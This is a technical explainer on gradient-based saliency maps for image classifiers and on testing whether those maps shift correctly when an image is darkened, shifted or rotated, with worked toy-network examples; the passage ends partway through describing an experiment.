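# Attention-map consistency: do gradient saliency maps change correctly when an image is transformed?

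## How gradient-based attention maps are computed

A gradient-based attention map is a heatmap that gives each pixel of an image a value for how sensitive an image classifier's output is to that pixel. The terms saliency map, sensitivity map and pixel attribution map mean much the same thing. Engineers use these maps to check which parts of an image a classification depends on. For example, a map can show that a network labeled a photograph "wolf" mostly because of the background, which is a bad reason even if the label is correct. To test the consistency of the map itself, the tester changes the image in a known way, works out how the map should change, and measures how far the new map is from the expected one.

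In *Verifying Attention Robustness of Deep Neural Networks against Semantic Perturbations*, Munakata, Urban and colleagues took a handwritten "8" from MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale digits, and darkened it step by step. The classifier's label stayed "8" throughout, but after enough darkening the attention map no longer marked the strokes of the digit. Moving the digit a few pixels to one side may also leave the label unchanged while changing which pixels it depends on. Comparing maps before and after can detect changes that comparing labels would miss, but only if the maps accurately show what the output depends on. Whether they do depends on how they are computed.

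In machine learning, "attention" can also refer to the attention layers in transformer networks, which mix information between parts of the input. Munakata and colleagues distinguish the two meanings in a footnote. The attention maps discussed here don't require attention layers, and most of the early ones came from networks without them.

### The classifier, the class score and the gradient

An image classifier is a function from images to classes. The image goes in as a long list of numbers, 784 of them for a 28-by-28 greyscale digit and 150,528 for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. Out comes one number per class. That number is the class score, or logit, and the class with the highest score becomes the label. Usually a last step called softmax converts the scores $S_1, S_2, \dots$ into probabilities that add up to one:

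$$P_c = \frac{\exp S_c}{\sum_k \exp S_k}$$

Brightening a single pixel by a tiny amount slightly raises or lowers the score for "8". The partial derivative of the score with respect to that pixel is the change in the score divided by the change in the pixel, as the change in the pixel shrinks towards zero. The gradient is the list of these derivatives, one for each pixel (or for each colour value of each pixel). Backpropagation, the algorithm that also supplies the gradients for training, computes the whole list in one backward pass through the network. For an attention map, the image varies and the weights stay fixed, whereas in training the weights vary and the image stays fixed.

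Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, explain why this list deserves the name of a map. If the score were a weighted sum of the pixels, $S_c(I) = w^T I + b$, the size of each weight would directly give the importance of its pixel. A deep network is far from linear, but close to one particular image $I_0$ a linear function approximates it:

$$S_c(I) \approx w^T I + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

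The gradient $w$ then serves as the weights. Where an entry is large, a small change to that pixel changes the score a lot. Simonyan and colleagues expected such pixels to lie on the object. As some evidence for this, they used the maps to draw boxes around objects in a public localisation contest. Their network, trained without any boxes, had an error rate of 46.4 percent with five guesses allowed per image. The winner, which was trained on the task, had an error rate of 29.9 percent.

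Munakata and colleagues put this into a general definition, and it is the one that a consistency test needs. For class $j$ and an image $x$ with $N$ input values,

$$\text{map}_j(x) = \text{filter}\left(\frac{\partial f_j(x)}{\partial x_1}, \dots, \frac{\partial f_j(x)}{\partial x_N}\right)$$

where $f_j$ is the class score and the filter is any image-processing step applied to the raw gradient. In their own work the filter is the identity (leave the gradient alone), the absolute value, or a smoothing step that replaces each value by the mean of the 3-by-3 square around it. With the absolute value the definition reduces to the map of Simonyan and colleagues.

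A gradient map describes one trained network, and another network with the same design and nearly the same accuracy can produce a quite different map. In *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand trained 30 copies of a common network, ResNet18, from different random starting weights. All of them reached between 87.4 and 89.1 percent accuracy. For each test image, they compared the average gradient map with the spread around that average. The ratio of signal to spread was about 0.59, meaning that the part of the map that differed between copies was larger than the part they shared. A consistency test compares two maps from the same network, so this spread does not directly affect the test, but the test's result applies only to that network.

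### Why a map can jump when the score does not

Most networks in this literature consist of many units called neurons. Each neuron applies a simple function to a weighted sum of its inputs, most often the rectified linear unit (ReLU), $\text{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$. If the sum is positive, the neuron is on and outputs the sum unchanged, and if it is negative, the neuron is off and outputs zero.

A "network" with three pixels and two neurons is enough to show what follows. Let the class score be

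$$f(x_1, x_2, x_3) = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) - \text{ReLU}(x_2 - x_3)$$

and start from the image $(1, 2, 1.99)$. The first neuron receives 3 and is on. The second receives 0.01 and is also on, just barely. The score is $3 - 0.01 = 2.99$. With both neurons on, the formula simplifies to $(x_1 + x_2) - (x_2 - x_3) = x_1 + x_3$, so the gradient is $(1, 0, 1)$. On this map the middle pixel does not matter at all.

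If the third pixel is brightened from 1.99 to 2.01, the second neuron receives $-0.01$ and turns off. The score rises by a third of one percent to 3, but the formula is now $x_1 + x_2$ and the gradient is $(1, 1, 0)$. The middle pixel has gone from no importance to full importance, and the third from full importance to none.

Both maps are exact, each within a region around its own image. The first image lies very near the edge of its region. Making its third pixel slightly brighter raises the score, but only until the pixel reaches 2, after which brightening it further has no effect.

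These neighbourhoods are called activation regions. An activation pattern is the list of which neurons are on and which are off, and an activation region is the set of all images that share one pattern. Inside a region, each ReLU either always passes its input on or always replaces it with zero, so the network is a linear function and its gradient is constant. Each neuron's on/off condition divides the space of images along a flat boundary, so each region is a convex body with flat faces. In the example, the boundary between the two regions is the plane $x_2 = x_3$. Pixel values are never negative, so the first neuron cannot turn off in a real image and there are no other regions. The largest network that Munakata and colleagues tested has 14,824 neurons, so the number of possible patterns is enormous, although many of them match no actual image.

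So the score of a ReLU network is continuous, but its map is piecewise constant, with sudden jumps between pieces. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, observed this in a full-size network, Inception v3. They gradually added a fixed pattern of faint random noise to a photograph and tracked the derivatives for the red, green and blue values of one pixel. The original and the noisy copy look identical to a person, and the network classified every image in the sequence correctly. The derivatives still swung widely, even relative to the largest entry in the gradient.

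This complicates a consistency test, because a map can change when the classification now depends on other parts of the image, as with the darkened "8", or when the transformation pushes the image over a boundary that makes almost no difference to the score. The raw gradient looks much the same in both cases. Much of the work in the more elaborate methods goes into reducing the second kind of change.

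### Turning a gradient into a heatmap

The raw gradient with respect to a colour image has three signed numbers per pixel, with no fixed range. Viewing it or comparing it with another map requires processing, and each step discards some information.

The sign of a gradient shows whether brightening a pixel would raise or lower the class score, and taking the absolute value removes it. Whether this loses useful information depends on the images. Smilkov and colleagues note that MNIST digits are always white on black, so a positive gradient has the same meaning throughout. In photographs, the sign also depends on the background. A dark ball on a bright background tends to give negative gradients and a white ball on a dark background positive ones, although both are evidence for "ball". On ImageNet, the large photograph collection behind most of these studies, they found that absolute values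 gave clearer maps. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) likewise found that plain gradient methods need absolute values to do well. However, absolute values can hide changes that a consistency test should detect. If a transformation flips the sign of every entry, whatever counted for the class now counts against it, but the absolute map stays the same and the two maps will appear to agree perfectly.

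Merging the colour channels has a similar cost. Simonyan and colleagues keep the largest magnitude among the three:

$$M_{ij} = \max_k |w_{ijk}|$$

where $i$ and $j$ give the row and column of the pixel and $k$ the colour. A pixel with gradient $(0.9, 0, 0)$, which matters only through its red value, then looks the same as one with $(0.9, 0.9, 0.9)$. Summing the signed values is another option, and it fails differently, since $(0.5, -0.5, 0)$ adds up to nothing.

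Rescaling is the step that people notice least. A common method subtracts the smallest value in the map and divides by the range, so that every map runs from 0 to 1. The maps $(1, 2, 3)$ and $(0.1, 0.2, 0.3)$ both become $(0, 0.5, 1)$, which hides a tenfold drop in sensitivity that darkening an image might well cause. After this step, 0 marks the lowest value in the map, even if that pixel affects the output. Dividing by the largest magnitude instead preserves the sign and the zero, but still removes the overall strength. Both methods depend on extreme values, so one outlying pixel can dim all the others. Smilkov and colleagues therefore cap the map at its 99th percentile before display, and report that without the cap a map may appear almost entirely black.

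These steps are fine for maps that people only look at, but a consistency measurement has to apply the same filter to both maps, and its result applies only to what the filter keeps.

### Class scores or probabilities

One choice comes before all the filters, namely which output to differentiate. The probability looks like the natural candidate, since it is what users of a classifier see. Woerl and colleagues show what goes wrong with it. By the chain rule,

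$$\nabla P_i = P_i \left( \nabla S_i - \sum_j P_j \nabla S_j \right)$$

The gradient is close to 0 when $P_i$ is close to 0, because the factor in front is small, and when $P_i$ is close to 1, because the sum in the brackets almost cancels $\nabla S_i$. With two classes the expression becomes $P_1 P_2 (\nabla S_1 - \nabla S_2)$. The factor $P_1 P_2$ is 0.25 when both classes have probability 0.5, and about 0.001 when the classifier is 99.9 percent confident. A transformation that only raised the confidence from 50 to 99.9 percent would shrink the map by a factor of about 250, with no change in the gradients of the scores.

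Simonyan and colleagues had another reason to prefer class scores. They were generating images to maximise the network's output for one class, and found that a class's probability can rise simply because the scores of the other classes fall. Maximising the class score instead makes the result depend only on that class.

But class scores also have a weakness. Softmax depends only on differences between scores, so adding the same quantity to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) uses this to object to class-score maps. If the function $10 x_3$ is added to every class score of a network, its predictions and training loss stay the same on every image, yet each class-score map gains an extra 10 at the third pixel. In principle, any pattern could be added to the maps this way. *Pre or Post-Softmax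 Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) makes the related point that two networks can behave identically around an image and still have very different class-score gradients, while their probability gradients agree.

The objection is mathematically sound, but it is less clear how much it matters for ordinary trained networks, since their gradients do show recognisable structure. Classification does not require this structure. The 2020 paper proposes that it arises because the class scores also contain an implicit model of what images of each class look like, and that the gradients look sensible when this model is close to the real distribution of images. The class score still seems the better choice for consistency tests, because its gradient does not fade as confidence grows and only the class score is linear inside an activation region. Where the objection matters,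 a tester can subtract one class score from another and differentiate the result, which removes any shared term.

### Input times gradient and Integrated Gradients

A gradient measures sensitivity, which is not the same as contribution. In a linear model with score $w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + \dots$, the first pixel contributes $w_1 x_1$ to the total, and a pixel with a large weight and a value of zero contributes nothing. Input times gradient carries this over to deep networks:

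$$M_i(x) = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

Multiplying the gradient by the image's pixel values tends to make the maps look crisper. Smilkov and colleagues warn that some of this crispness may come from the photograph, because a sharp edge in the image produces an edge in the product even where the gradient has none. If black has the value 0, the product is also 0 at every black pixel, so the map for a black ball on a white background shows nothing on the ball, even when the classifier recognises it correctly.

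*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) starts from a different fault, which affects the gradient with or without the multiplication. Take a network with one input, $f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$. As $x$ goes from 0 to 1, the output rises from 0 to 1, and then the function saturates and the output stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so the map shows the input as irrelevant, although nothing else could have raised the output. Very strong evidence for a class can disappear from a gradient map in the same way.

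Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight line of images. The line starts at a baseline $x'$, a reference image that should contain no signal, and ends at the actual image $x$:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

For the saturated function, with baseline 0 and input 2, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The integral is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance 2 gives 1, which equals the rise in the output. In general, the values of the map add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called completeness. In practice, a program approximates the integral with a sum. It blends the baseline and the image in $m$ equal steps, computes a gradient at each blend, averages the gradients and multiplies by $x - x'$. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300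 steps are enough to approximate the integral within 5 percent, and they advise checking that the map's values add up to the difference in output.

They defined $F$ as a probability, with values between 0 and 1, though later users often substitute the class score. They also argued that theirs was the only method of its kind to meet a short list of requirements. Other researchers found counterexamples, but Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, have since given four sets of requirements that only integrated gradients meets.

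The usual baseline for images is black. A pixel equal to its baseline gets the value zero whatever the gradients are, so black pixels are again a problem. Sundararajan and colleagues mention an image of pure noise as an alternative but think black may give cleaner edges. The choice of baseline matters more when the image's brightness changes. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) found that when a constant shift was added to the input and the network was adjusted to cancel it, the plain gradient map stayed the same, but input times gradient and Integrated Gradients with an all-zero baseline changed.

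### SmoothGrad

Smilkov and colleagues answer the jumping derivatives directly, by averaging. SmoothGrad makes $n$ copies of the image, adds fresh random noise to each copy, computes the gradient for every one, and takes the mean:

$$\hat{M}_c(x) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{k=1}^{n} M_c(x + \varepsilon_k), \qquad \varepsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

Here $M_c$ is the plain gradient and $\sigma$ is the strength of the noise. The maps looked best with $\sigma$ between 10 and 20 percent of the range of pixel values, and changed little beyond 50 copies. The copies fall on both sides of nearby region boundaries, so the mean combines the gradients of many regions, weighting each by how often a copy lands there.

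They judged the maps to be better by looking at them, including those for a random sample of 200 images, because there was no correct map to compare with. They acknowledge this, and also that the sharpening may have a cause other than the one they propose. The noise also creates a problem, because many noisy copies contain pixel values darker than black or brighter than white, which no real image has. *AdaptGrad* (2024) estimates that these copies cause up to 12.6 percent of the remaining speckle.

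### Guided Backpropagation

Guided Backpropagation cleans up the map by changing the backward pass itself. When the ordinary backward pass reaches a ReLU, it lets the signal $R$ through if the neuron was on and blocks it otherwise. An earlier technique, the deconvolutional network, ignores whether the neuron was on and blocks $R$ whenever $R$ is negative. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, apply both conditions at once. With $z$ for the sum that entered the neuron on the forward pass:

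- ordinary gradient: pass $R$ if $z > 0$
- deconvolutional network: pass $R$ if $R > 0$
- Guided Backpropagation: pass $R$ if $z > 0$ and $R > 0$

Guided backpropagation sets negative gradients to zero as it passes the signal back through each ReLU layer. The resulting images are sharp, but Springenberg and colleagues point out that they are not the gradient of any function. Other researchers later found that the images depend surprisingly little on the trained model.

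The three-pixel network shows how differently these methods treat the same boundary. The values below are calculated from the formulas, and the SmoothGrad values are means over very many noisy copies.

| Method | Map at (1, 2, 1.99) | Map at (1, 2, 2.01) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | (1, 0, 1) | (1, 1, 0) |
| Input times gradient | (1, 0, 1.99) | (1, 2, 0) |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline (0, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 1.99) | (1, 2, 0) |
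| Integrated Gradients, baseline (0, 0, 3) | (1, 1.993, −0.003) | (1, 2, 0) |
| SmoothGrad, σ = 0.1 | (1, 0.47, 0.53) | (1, 0.53, 0.47) |
| Guided Backpropagation | (1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0) |

Integrated Gradients with a black baseline jumps as much as input times gradient. Blending with black only scales the image, which never changes whether $x_2$ exceeds $x_3$, so the whole line from the baseline to the image stays inside one region. Neurons in real networks also add a constant to their sums, so the line usually crosses boundaries. With the baseline $(0, 0, 3)$, nearly all of the line lies on the same side of the boundary for both images, and the jump almost disappears. SmoothGrad reduces the jump from 1 to about 0.06.

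Guided Backpropagation has no jump, but a map can be steady because it leaves out the part that changes. Here, the second neuron enters the score with a minus sign, so the rule discards it for every image, including the first, where the third pixel does affect the score.

### Grad-CAM

*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) stops the backward pass before it reaches the pixels. The method relies on the layers of a convolutional network, which contain stacks of small grids called feature maps. Each feature map responds to one kind of pattern and roughly records where it occurs in the image. Grad-CAM usually uses the last convolutional layer and has four steps.

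1. Compute the gradient of the class score $S_c$, before softmax, with respect to every cell of every feature map $A^k$.
2. Average that gradient over the $Z$ cells of each feature map, which gives one weight per map: $\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} \partial S_c / \partial A^k_{ij}$.
3. Add up the feature maps with these weights and set negative totals to zero: $L = \text{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\right)$.
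4. Enlarge the result to the size of the image, typically by bilinear interpolation, which fills in the values between cells by blending their neighbours.

The third step drops evidence against the class. Selvaraju and colleagues include this step because the maps sometimes spread onto objects of other classes without it. Grad-CAM maps separate classes well. In a photograph with a cat and a dog, the map for each class covers the correct animal, while pixel-level maps from Guided Backpropagation look nearly the same for both classes. When used to draw boxes around objects, with VGG-16 and one guess per image, Grad-CAM had an error rate of 56.5 percent, against 61.1 percent for the plain gradient.

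Grad-CAM loses fine detail. In VGG-16 the last grid has 14 by 14 cells, so on an image 224 pixels wide each cell covers a square of 16 by 16 pixels. Other common networks end in a 7-by-7 grid, where each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels. Enlarging the grid produces the smooth blobs in the finished picture but adds no information to the original 196 or 49 numbers. In a consistency test, this coarseness helps by hiding the speckle of the raw gradient, but it also means the grid can't exactly reproduce a shift smaller than one cell, such as five pixels.

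Grad-CAM does not quite fit the general definition given earlier, because it takes gradients with respect to a hidden layer instead of the pixels. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad do not quite fit either, because they need gradients at many images instead of one. Munakata and colleagues use the plain gradient in their proofs because it is constant inside a region, and they leave smoothed and integrated gradients to future work.

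### Vision transformers

Since 2020 many image classifiers have been vision transformers. Such a network cuts the image into square patches, often of 16 by 16 pixels, turns each patch into a list of numbers called a token, and mixes the tokens in attention layers. In the standard design an extra class token collects the information for the final decision. The class score can still be backpropagated to the pixels, but the patches can leave a grid in the resulting map. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) compared pixel maps from a vision transformer and two convolutional networks, and only the transformer's had a visible grid, because the backward signal enters each patch separately. *DAVE* (Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues, 2026) describes a second problem, which comes from the derivative itself. It writes each layer as $F(x) = L(x)\,x$ plus a constant, where the matrix $L(x)$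 depends on the input. By the product rule, the derivative then has two parts: $L(x)$, which is what the layer does to this input, and a term for how $L$ would change if the input changed. The second term is zero inside an activation region of a plain ReLU layer, but in an attention layer it is nonzero and can be much larger than the first. The DAVE method drops the second term, computes the first on 50 slightly rotated and noisy copies of the image, rotates the results back, averages them, and multiplies the average by the input. On DeiT-III, a recent transformer, DAVE scored 65.8 percent on a test of whether the map picks out the right object, and the best competing method scored 53.8 percent. The averaging favours whatever moves with the image, so the method partly builds in the property that a consistency test measures.

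Other methods for transformers work at the level of patches. Cui, Fan and Chen (2026), in *Transformer Interpretability from Perspective of Attention and Gradient*, study a widely used one that does bring the two senses of "attention" together. It takes the table of weights $A$ with which an attention layer mixes its tokens, multiplies each entry by the gradient of the class score with respect to that entry, sets negative gradients to zero, averages over the layer's parallel copies (its "heads"), and adds the identity matrix $I$ for the information that bypasses the layer:

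$$\bar{A} = I + \text{mean}_h\left( (\nabla A)^+ \odot A \right)$$

Multiplying these tables across all layers produces a final table whose class-token row has one value per patch. Here too, the treatment of signs affects what the map can show. With absolute values, the map marked objects but did not distinguish between classes. With signed values, it separated two animals in one picture well but did poorly on pictures with a single object. Not every transformer allows this kind of calculation. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) tested seven transformers and found that two other methods that use the attention tables, Attention Rollout and AttnLRP, worked on only one. The rest have no single table linking a class token to the whole image.

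Grad-CAM is also common on transformers, where the name can refer to many different methods. The program has to drop the class token, arrange the remaining tokens in a grid, and treat each component of the token vectors as a feature map. But it can take the tokens from any layer and from several points inside a layer, and it can average the gradient over the patches or use the gradient at the class token. Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers*, count well over 100 plausible maps for one standard model and one image. Some highlight the dog in the test photograph, some are almost the inverse of those, and some from the last layer are nearly blank because only that layer's class token is used in the final decision. Of 175 papers that used Grad-CAM or a close relative on transformers, 101 cited only work designed for convolutional networks. Two consistency scores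 for "Grad-CAM on a vision transformer" may therefore come from different methods, and a reader can't tell without knowing the layer, the tokens and the weighting.

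## What it means for a map to change correctly

A consistency test requires a fixed network, class score, method and filter. It also requires an expected map, which is the map that would be correct for the transformed image. If a digit moves five pixels to the right, a map that stays where it was is wrong.

### Attention inconsistency

Munakata and colleagues put this into a formula. Let $g(\theta, x)$ be the image $x$ after a transformation of strength $\theta$, with $\theta = 0$ leaving the image alone. For darkening, $\theta$ is the amount subtracted from every pixel, and pixels that would fall below black stay black. The attention inconsistency is

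$$\text{ai}(x; \theta) = \sum_j \text{dist}\Big( \text{map}_j\big(g(\theta, x)\big),\ \tilde{g}\big(\theta, \text{map}_j(x)\big) \Big)$$

The first item inside the brackets is the actual map, computed from the transformed image. The second is the expected map, found by computing the original image's map and then applying a matching change, $\tilde{g}$, to it. The distance can be any measure of how far apart two lists of numbers are, such as the L2 distance (the square root of the sum of squared differences). A later section discusses which measure to choose.

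The sum runs over all classes $j$, including those that the network rejects. If a classifier's map for "8" follows the digit perfectly but its map for "3" does not, the total is above zero. Including every class is reasonable because the label depends on how all the scores compare. But the total also grows with the number of classes, so a value from a ten-class network is hard to compare with one from a thousand-class network. Other definitions use only one class. Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition*, require the labeled class's map for the transformed image to roughly equal its map for the original image after the same transformation is applied to that map.

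The three-pixel network from the previous section has a single score, $\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) - \text{ReLU}(x_2 - x_3)$. At the image $(1, 2, 1.99)$, the gradient map is $(1, 0, 1)$. Darkening every pixel by 0.5 gives $(0.5, 1.5, 1.49)$, where the map is still $(1, 0, 1)$. If darkening is expected to leave the map unchanged, the inconsistency is 0.

Shifting the original pixels one place to the right, with the last pixel re-entering on the left, gives the image $(1.99, 1, 2)$, whose map is $(1, 1, 0)$. The old map shifted by one place is also $(1, 1, 0)$, so the inconsistency is again 0. Another shift gives $(2, 1.99, 1)$. The actual map is now $(1, 0, 1)$, but the expected map is $(0, 1, 1)$, and the L2 distance between them is about 1.41. The scores at the three positions are 2.99, 2.99 and 3.00, too close to draw attention to the last shift.

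All of this depends on $\tilde{g}$, the rule that gives the expected map. The tester, not the network, has to supply this rule, and it may use only the old map and the strength of the transformation. Munakata and colleagues expect a brightness change to leave the map unchanged and a translation to move the map by the same amount as the image. They also place patches on images, but state no rule for those.

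For many image changes, nobody can state a rule for how the map should change. If a dog turns its head between two photographs, both should be labeled "dog", but no formula turns the first map into the correct second one. A tester could measure the distance between the two maps, but without an expected map, they couldn't tell whether a large distance was a fault in the network or what a good network should produce.

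### Invariance and equivariance

"The map stays the same" describes invariance, and "the map moves with the image" describes equivariance. A function is invariant under a transformation if its output stays the same when the input is transformed, and equivariant if its output undergoes the same transformation as the input. A cat detector should be invariant under small shifts, but a program that outlines the cat should be equivariant because the outline has to move with the cat.

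Crabbé and van der Schaar (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance*, turn both properties into scores for explanations. They start from a classifier that is itself invariant under a group $G$ of transformations. A group is a set that includes doing nothing, contains an undoing step for each member, and contains the result of any two members applied in turn. The four rotations by multiples of 90 degrees form one. For an explanation $e(x)$, the scores are

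$$\text{Inv}(e, x) = \frac{1}{|G|} \sum_{g \in G} s\big(e(gx),\, e(x)\big), \qquad \text{Equiv}(e, x) = \frac{1}{|G|} \sum_{g \in G} s\big(e(gx),\, g\,e(x)\big)$$

where $|G|$ is the number of transformations and $s$ is the cosine similarity, $s(a,b) = a \cdot b / (\|a\| \|b\|)$. A score of 1 means that the property holds for every transformation in the group.

The right score depends on the type of explanation. Some methods list the training images that most influenced a prediction. That list should stay the same when the test image moves, so we test it for invariance. An attention map has one value per pixel, so its values should move with the image, and we test it for equivariance.

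The equivariance score makes the same comparison as attention inconsistency, with $g\,e(x)$ as the expected map, but it averages over many transformations and ignores the overall strength of the map. Crabbé and van der Schaar argue that strength can be ignored because maps that differ only by a constant factor rank all pixels in the same order. The average includes the identity transformation, which leaves the image unchanged and always scores 1. With the eight rotations and reflections of a square, a method that scored 0 on the other seven would still average 0.125.

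### The gradient of an invariant score

For the plain gradient, the expected map need not be a matter of intuition. Suppose a transformation multiplies the image by an invertible matrix $A$, and the class score is invariant, so that $f(Ax) = f(x)$ for all $x$. Differentiating both sides with respect to $x$, with the chain rule on the left, gives

$$A^T\, \nabla f(Ax) = \nabla f(x), \qquad \text{so} \qquad \nabla f(Ax) = A^{-T}\, \nabla f(x)$$

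Here $\nabla f(Ax)$ is the gradient map at the transformed image, and $A^{-T}$ is the inverse of $A$, transposed.

Cyclic shifts, mirror reflections and rotations by 90 degrees only rearrange pixels. In a cyclic shift, pixels that leave at one edge re-enter at the opposite edge. The matrix $A$ of such a rearrangement is a permutation matrix, whose inverse equals its transpose. Therefore $A^{-T} = A$ and the formula becomes $\nabla f(Ax) = A \nabla f(x)$, which means the map moves exactly as the image does. The derivation does not cover an ordinary shift that pushes pixels off the edge, because that shift has no inverse.

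If adding a constant $b$ to every pixel never changes the model's output, so that $f(x + b) = f(x)$ for all $x$, then the gradients at $x$ and $x + b$ are equal. This is the basis for the rule that a brightness change should leave the saliency map unchanged.

Contrast scaling gives a less obvious result. It multiplies every pixel by the same number $c$, so $A^{-T}$ divides by $c$:

$$\nabla f(cx) = \frac{1}{c}\, \nabla f(x)$$

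When a score doesn't depend on contrast, halving the contrast doubles its gradient. For example, the score $x_1 / x_2$ depends only on the ratio of two pixels. At $(2, 4)$ the score is 0.5 and its gradient is $(0.25, -0.125)$. At half the contrast, $(1, 2)$, the score is still 0.5 but the gradient is $(0.5, -0.25)$. A tester who expected the gradient map to stay the same would report an inconsistency, even though the score doesn't depend on contrast. Input times gradient stays at $(0.5, -0.5)$ because halving the pixels cancels the doubling of the gradient.

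The three-pixel network responds to contrast differently. Its neurons add no constants, so halving the pixels halves the score, and in general $f(cx) = c f(x)$. Differentiating this gives $\nabla f(cx) = \nabla f(x)$, so "unchanged" is the correct rule for this network. The expected map therefore depends on how the network's score responds to the transformation. Most real networks fit neither formula exactly. A continuous score that ignored contrast on all images would have to be constant, because repeated halving brings every image arbitrarily close to black, so every image would have the same score as the black image. The law can still hold around one image $x$, since the derivation only needs $f(Ay) = f(y)$ for images $y$ close to $x$.

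### Baselines and layers

Methods that do more than take one gradient need further conditions. Crabbé and van der Schaar prove that input times gradient and Integrated Gradients are equivariant for an invariant score if the transformation permutes the pixels and leaves the baseline unchanged. Integrated Gradients multiplies the difference between the image and the baseline by the average gradient along the line between them. If the baseline does not change, permuting the image permutes that difference and every point on the line in the same way. By the gradient law, the gradients are permuted too, and so is the product.

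A black or uniformly grey baseline meets the condition, but other baselines can fail it. For example, with the score $x_1 + x_2 + x_3$, the uniform image $(3, 3, 3)$ and the baseline $(1, 0, 0)$, Integrated Gradients gives the map $(2, 3, 3)$. Shifting the image by one place leaves it unchanged, so the map is again $(2, 3, 3)$, while the expected map is $(3, 2, 3)$. Rearranging the pixels never changes this score, so the inconsistency comes entirely from the baseline.

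The tester can also transform the baseline along with the image. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) includes a proof for this case, limited to reflections and rotations by multiples of 90 degrees and to a variant of Integrated Gradients that follows a curved path from baseline to image. The baseline can then be random noise, provided the tester transforms the same noise instead of drawing new noise.

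Methods that read a network's inner layers, such as Grad-CAM, need more than an invariant score, because two networks can compute the same scores through different layers. *HiLRP* (Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues, 2026) gives the stronger condition for one such method, which passes the class score back through a vision transformer and divides it at each layer among that layer's inputs. The resulting maps are equivariant if the contents of every layer move with the image. Swin, a widely used transformer that computes attention inside small windows, does not meet this condition. Its windows are seven tokens wide and fixed to the canvas, while a later step merges tokens in pairs, and the two grids do not line up after a shift. Nishankar and colleagues therefore confirmed exact equivariance only on an idealised model in which the image wraps around.

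### Does the same prediction call for the same map?

The gradient law requires the score to be invariant on a whole neighbourhood of images. Many arguments for consistency tests rest on a much weaker assumption. Wróbel and colleagues, for instance, reason that vision models recognise the same content after a small rotation or shift, so their predictions are approximately invariant. They conclude that a map meant to locate the evidence should move with the image.

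Equal scores on an image and its transformed copy do not guarantee that the gradient map changes correctly. For example, if the score is $x_1^2 + x_2$ on two pixels and the transformation swaps them, the images $(0.2, 0.8)$ and $(0.8, 0.2)$ both score 0.84. The gradient at the first is $(0.4, 1)$, so the expected map at the second is $(1, 0.4)$, but the actual gradient there is $(1.6, 1)$. A small change to one pixel makes the scores differ. If the 0.2 becomes 0.21 in both images, the scores become 0.8441 and 0.85.

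Even if a score is nearly invariant on all images, its gradient map may not change correctly when an image is transformed. Adding $0.001 \sin(1000\, x_1)$ to any invariant score, where $x_1$ is the value of the first pixel, changes the score by at most 0.001, too little to matter for a classification. But the derivative of the added term is $\cos(1000\, x_1)$, which ranges from $-1$ to 1. If the original gradient was 1 at every pixel, the new one can be anywhere from 0 to 2 at the first pixel, and changing that pixel by about 0.003 can move it from one end of that range to the other.

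A bound on a function does not by itself bound its slope. If a function stays within $\pm\varepsilon$ along a line and its second derivative stays within $\pm K$, its slope is at most $\sqrt{2 \varepsilon K}$, so small values force small slopes when the curvature is limited. A ReLU network has kinks, where no finite $K$ exists, so this guarantee does not apply.

This also shows exactly what a failed test means for plain gradients. Let $h(x) = f(Ax) - f(x)$ be the difference in score between the copy and the original. For a permutation $A$, the L2 distance between the actual and expected gradient maps equals the length of $\nabla h(x)$. In the swap example, $\nabla h = (0.6, 0.6)$, which has length 0.85, the same as the distance between $(1.6, 1)$ and $(1, 0.4)$. The test therefore measures how fast the difference between the two scores would change if the pixels changed slightly. This can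 be large even when the two images get the same label, because a label comparison only checks whether the scores already differ enough to change the top class.

Jiao and colleagues start from the better premise that maps should correspond when the model relies on corresponding evidence. They note that a network may keep the correct label after a flip while switching from the object to an irrelevant region, and that a faithful map should reveal the switch. With raw gradients, however, such a switch still looks much like a harmless jump.

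### Experiments on invariant and nearly invariant networks

Crabbé and van der Schaar measured how much of this happens in trained networks. Their experiments also cover molecules, point clouds and text, but the clearest ones for attention maps use FashionMNIST, a set of 28-by-28-pixel greyscale pictures of clothing in ten classes. They added ten black pixels to each side of the pictures, then applied 100 combinations of cyclic shifts along the two axes. The border keeps the garment from wrapping around the edge, so a shift loses no information.

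The experiment uses three networks. The All-CNN is invariant to shifts by design. Its convolutional layers treat opposite edges of the image as joined, so shifting the image shifts the feature maps, and the network then averages each feature map over all positions, which discards the position. The other two networks replace the averaging with a list of all the values in the last convolutional layer, so later layers can give each position a different weight. Of these two, the Augmented-CNN was trained on randomly shifted images and the Standard-CNN was not.

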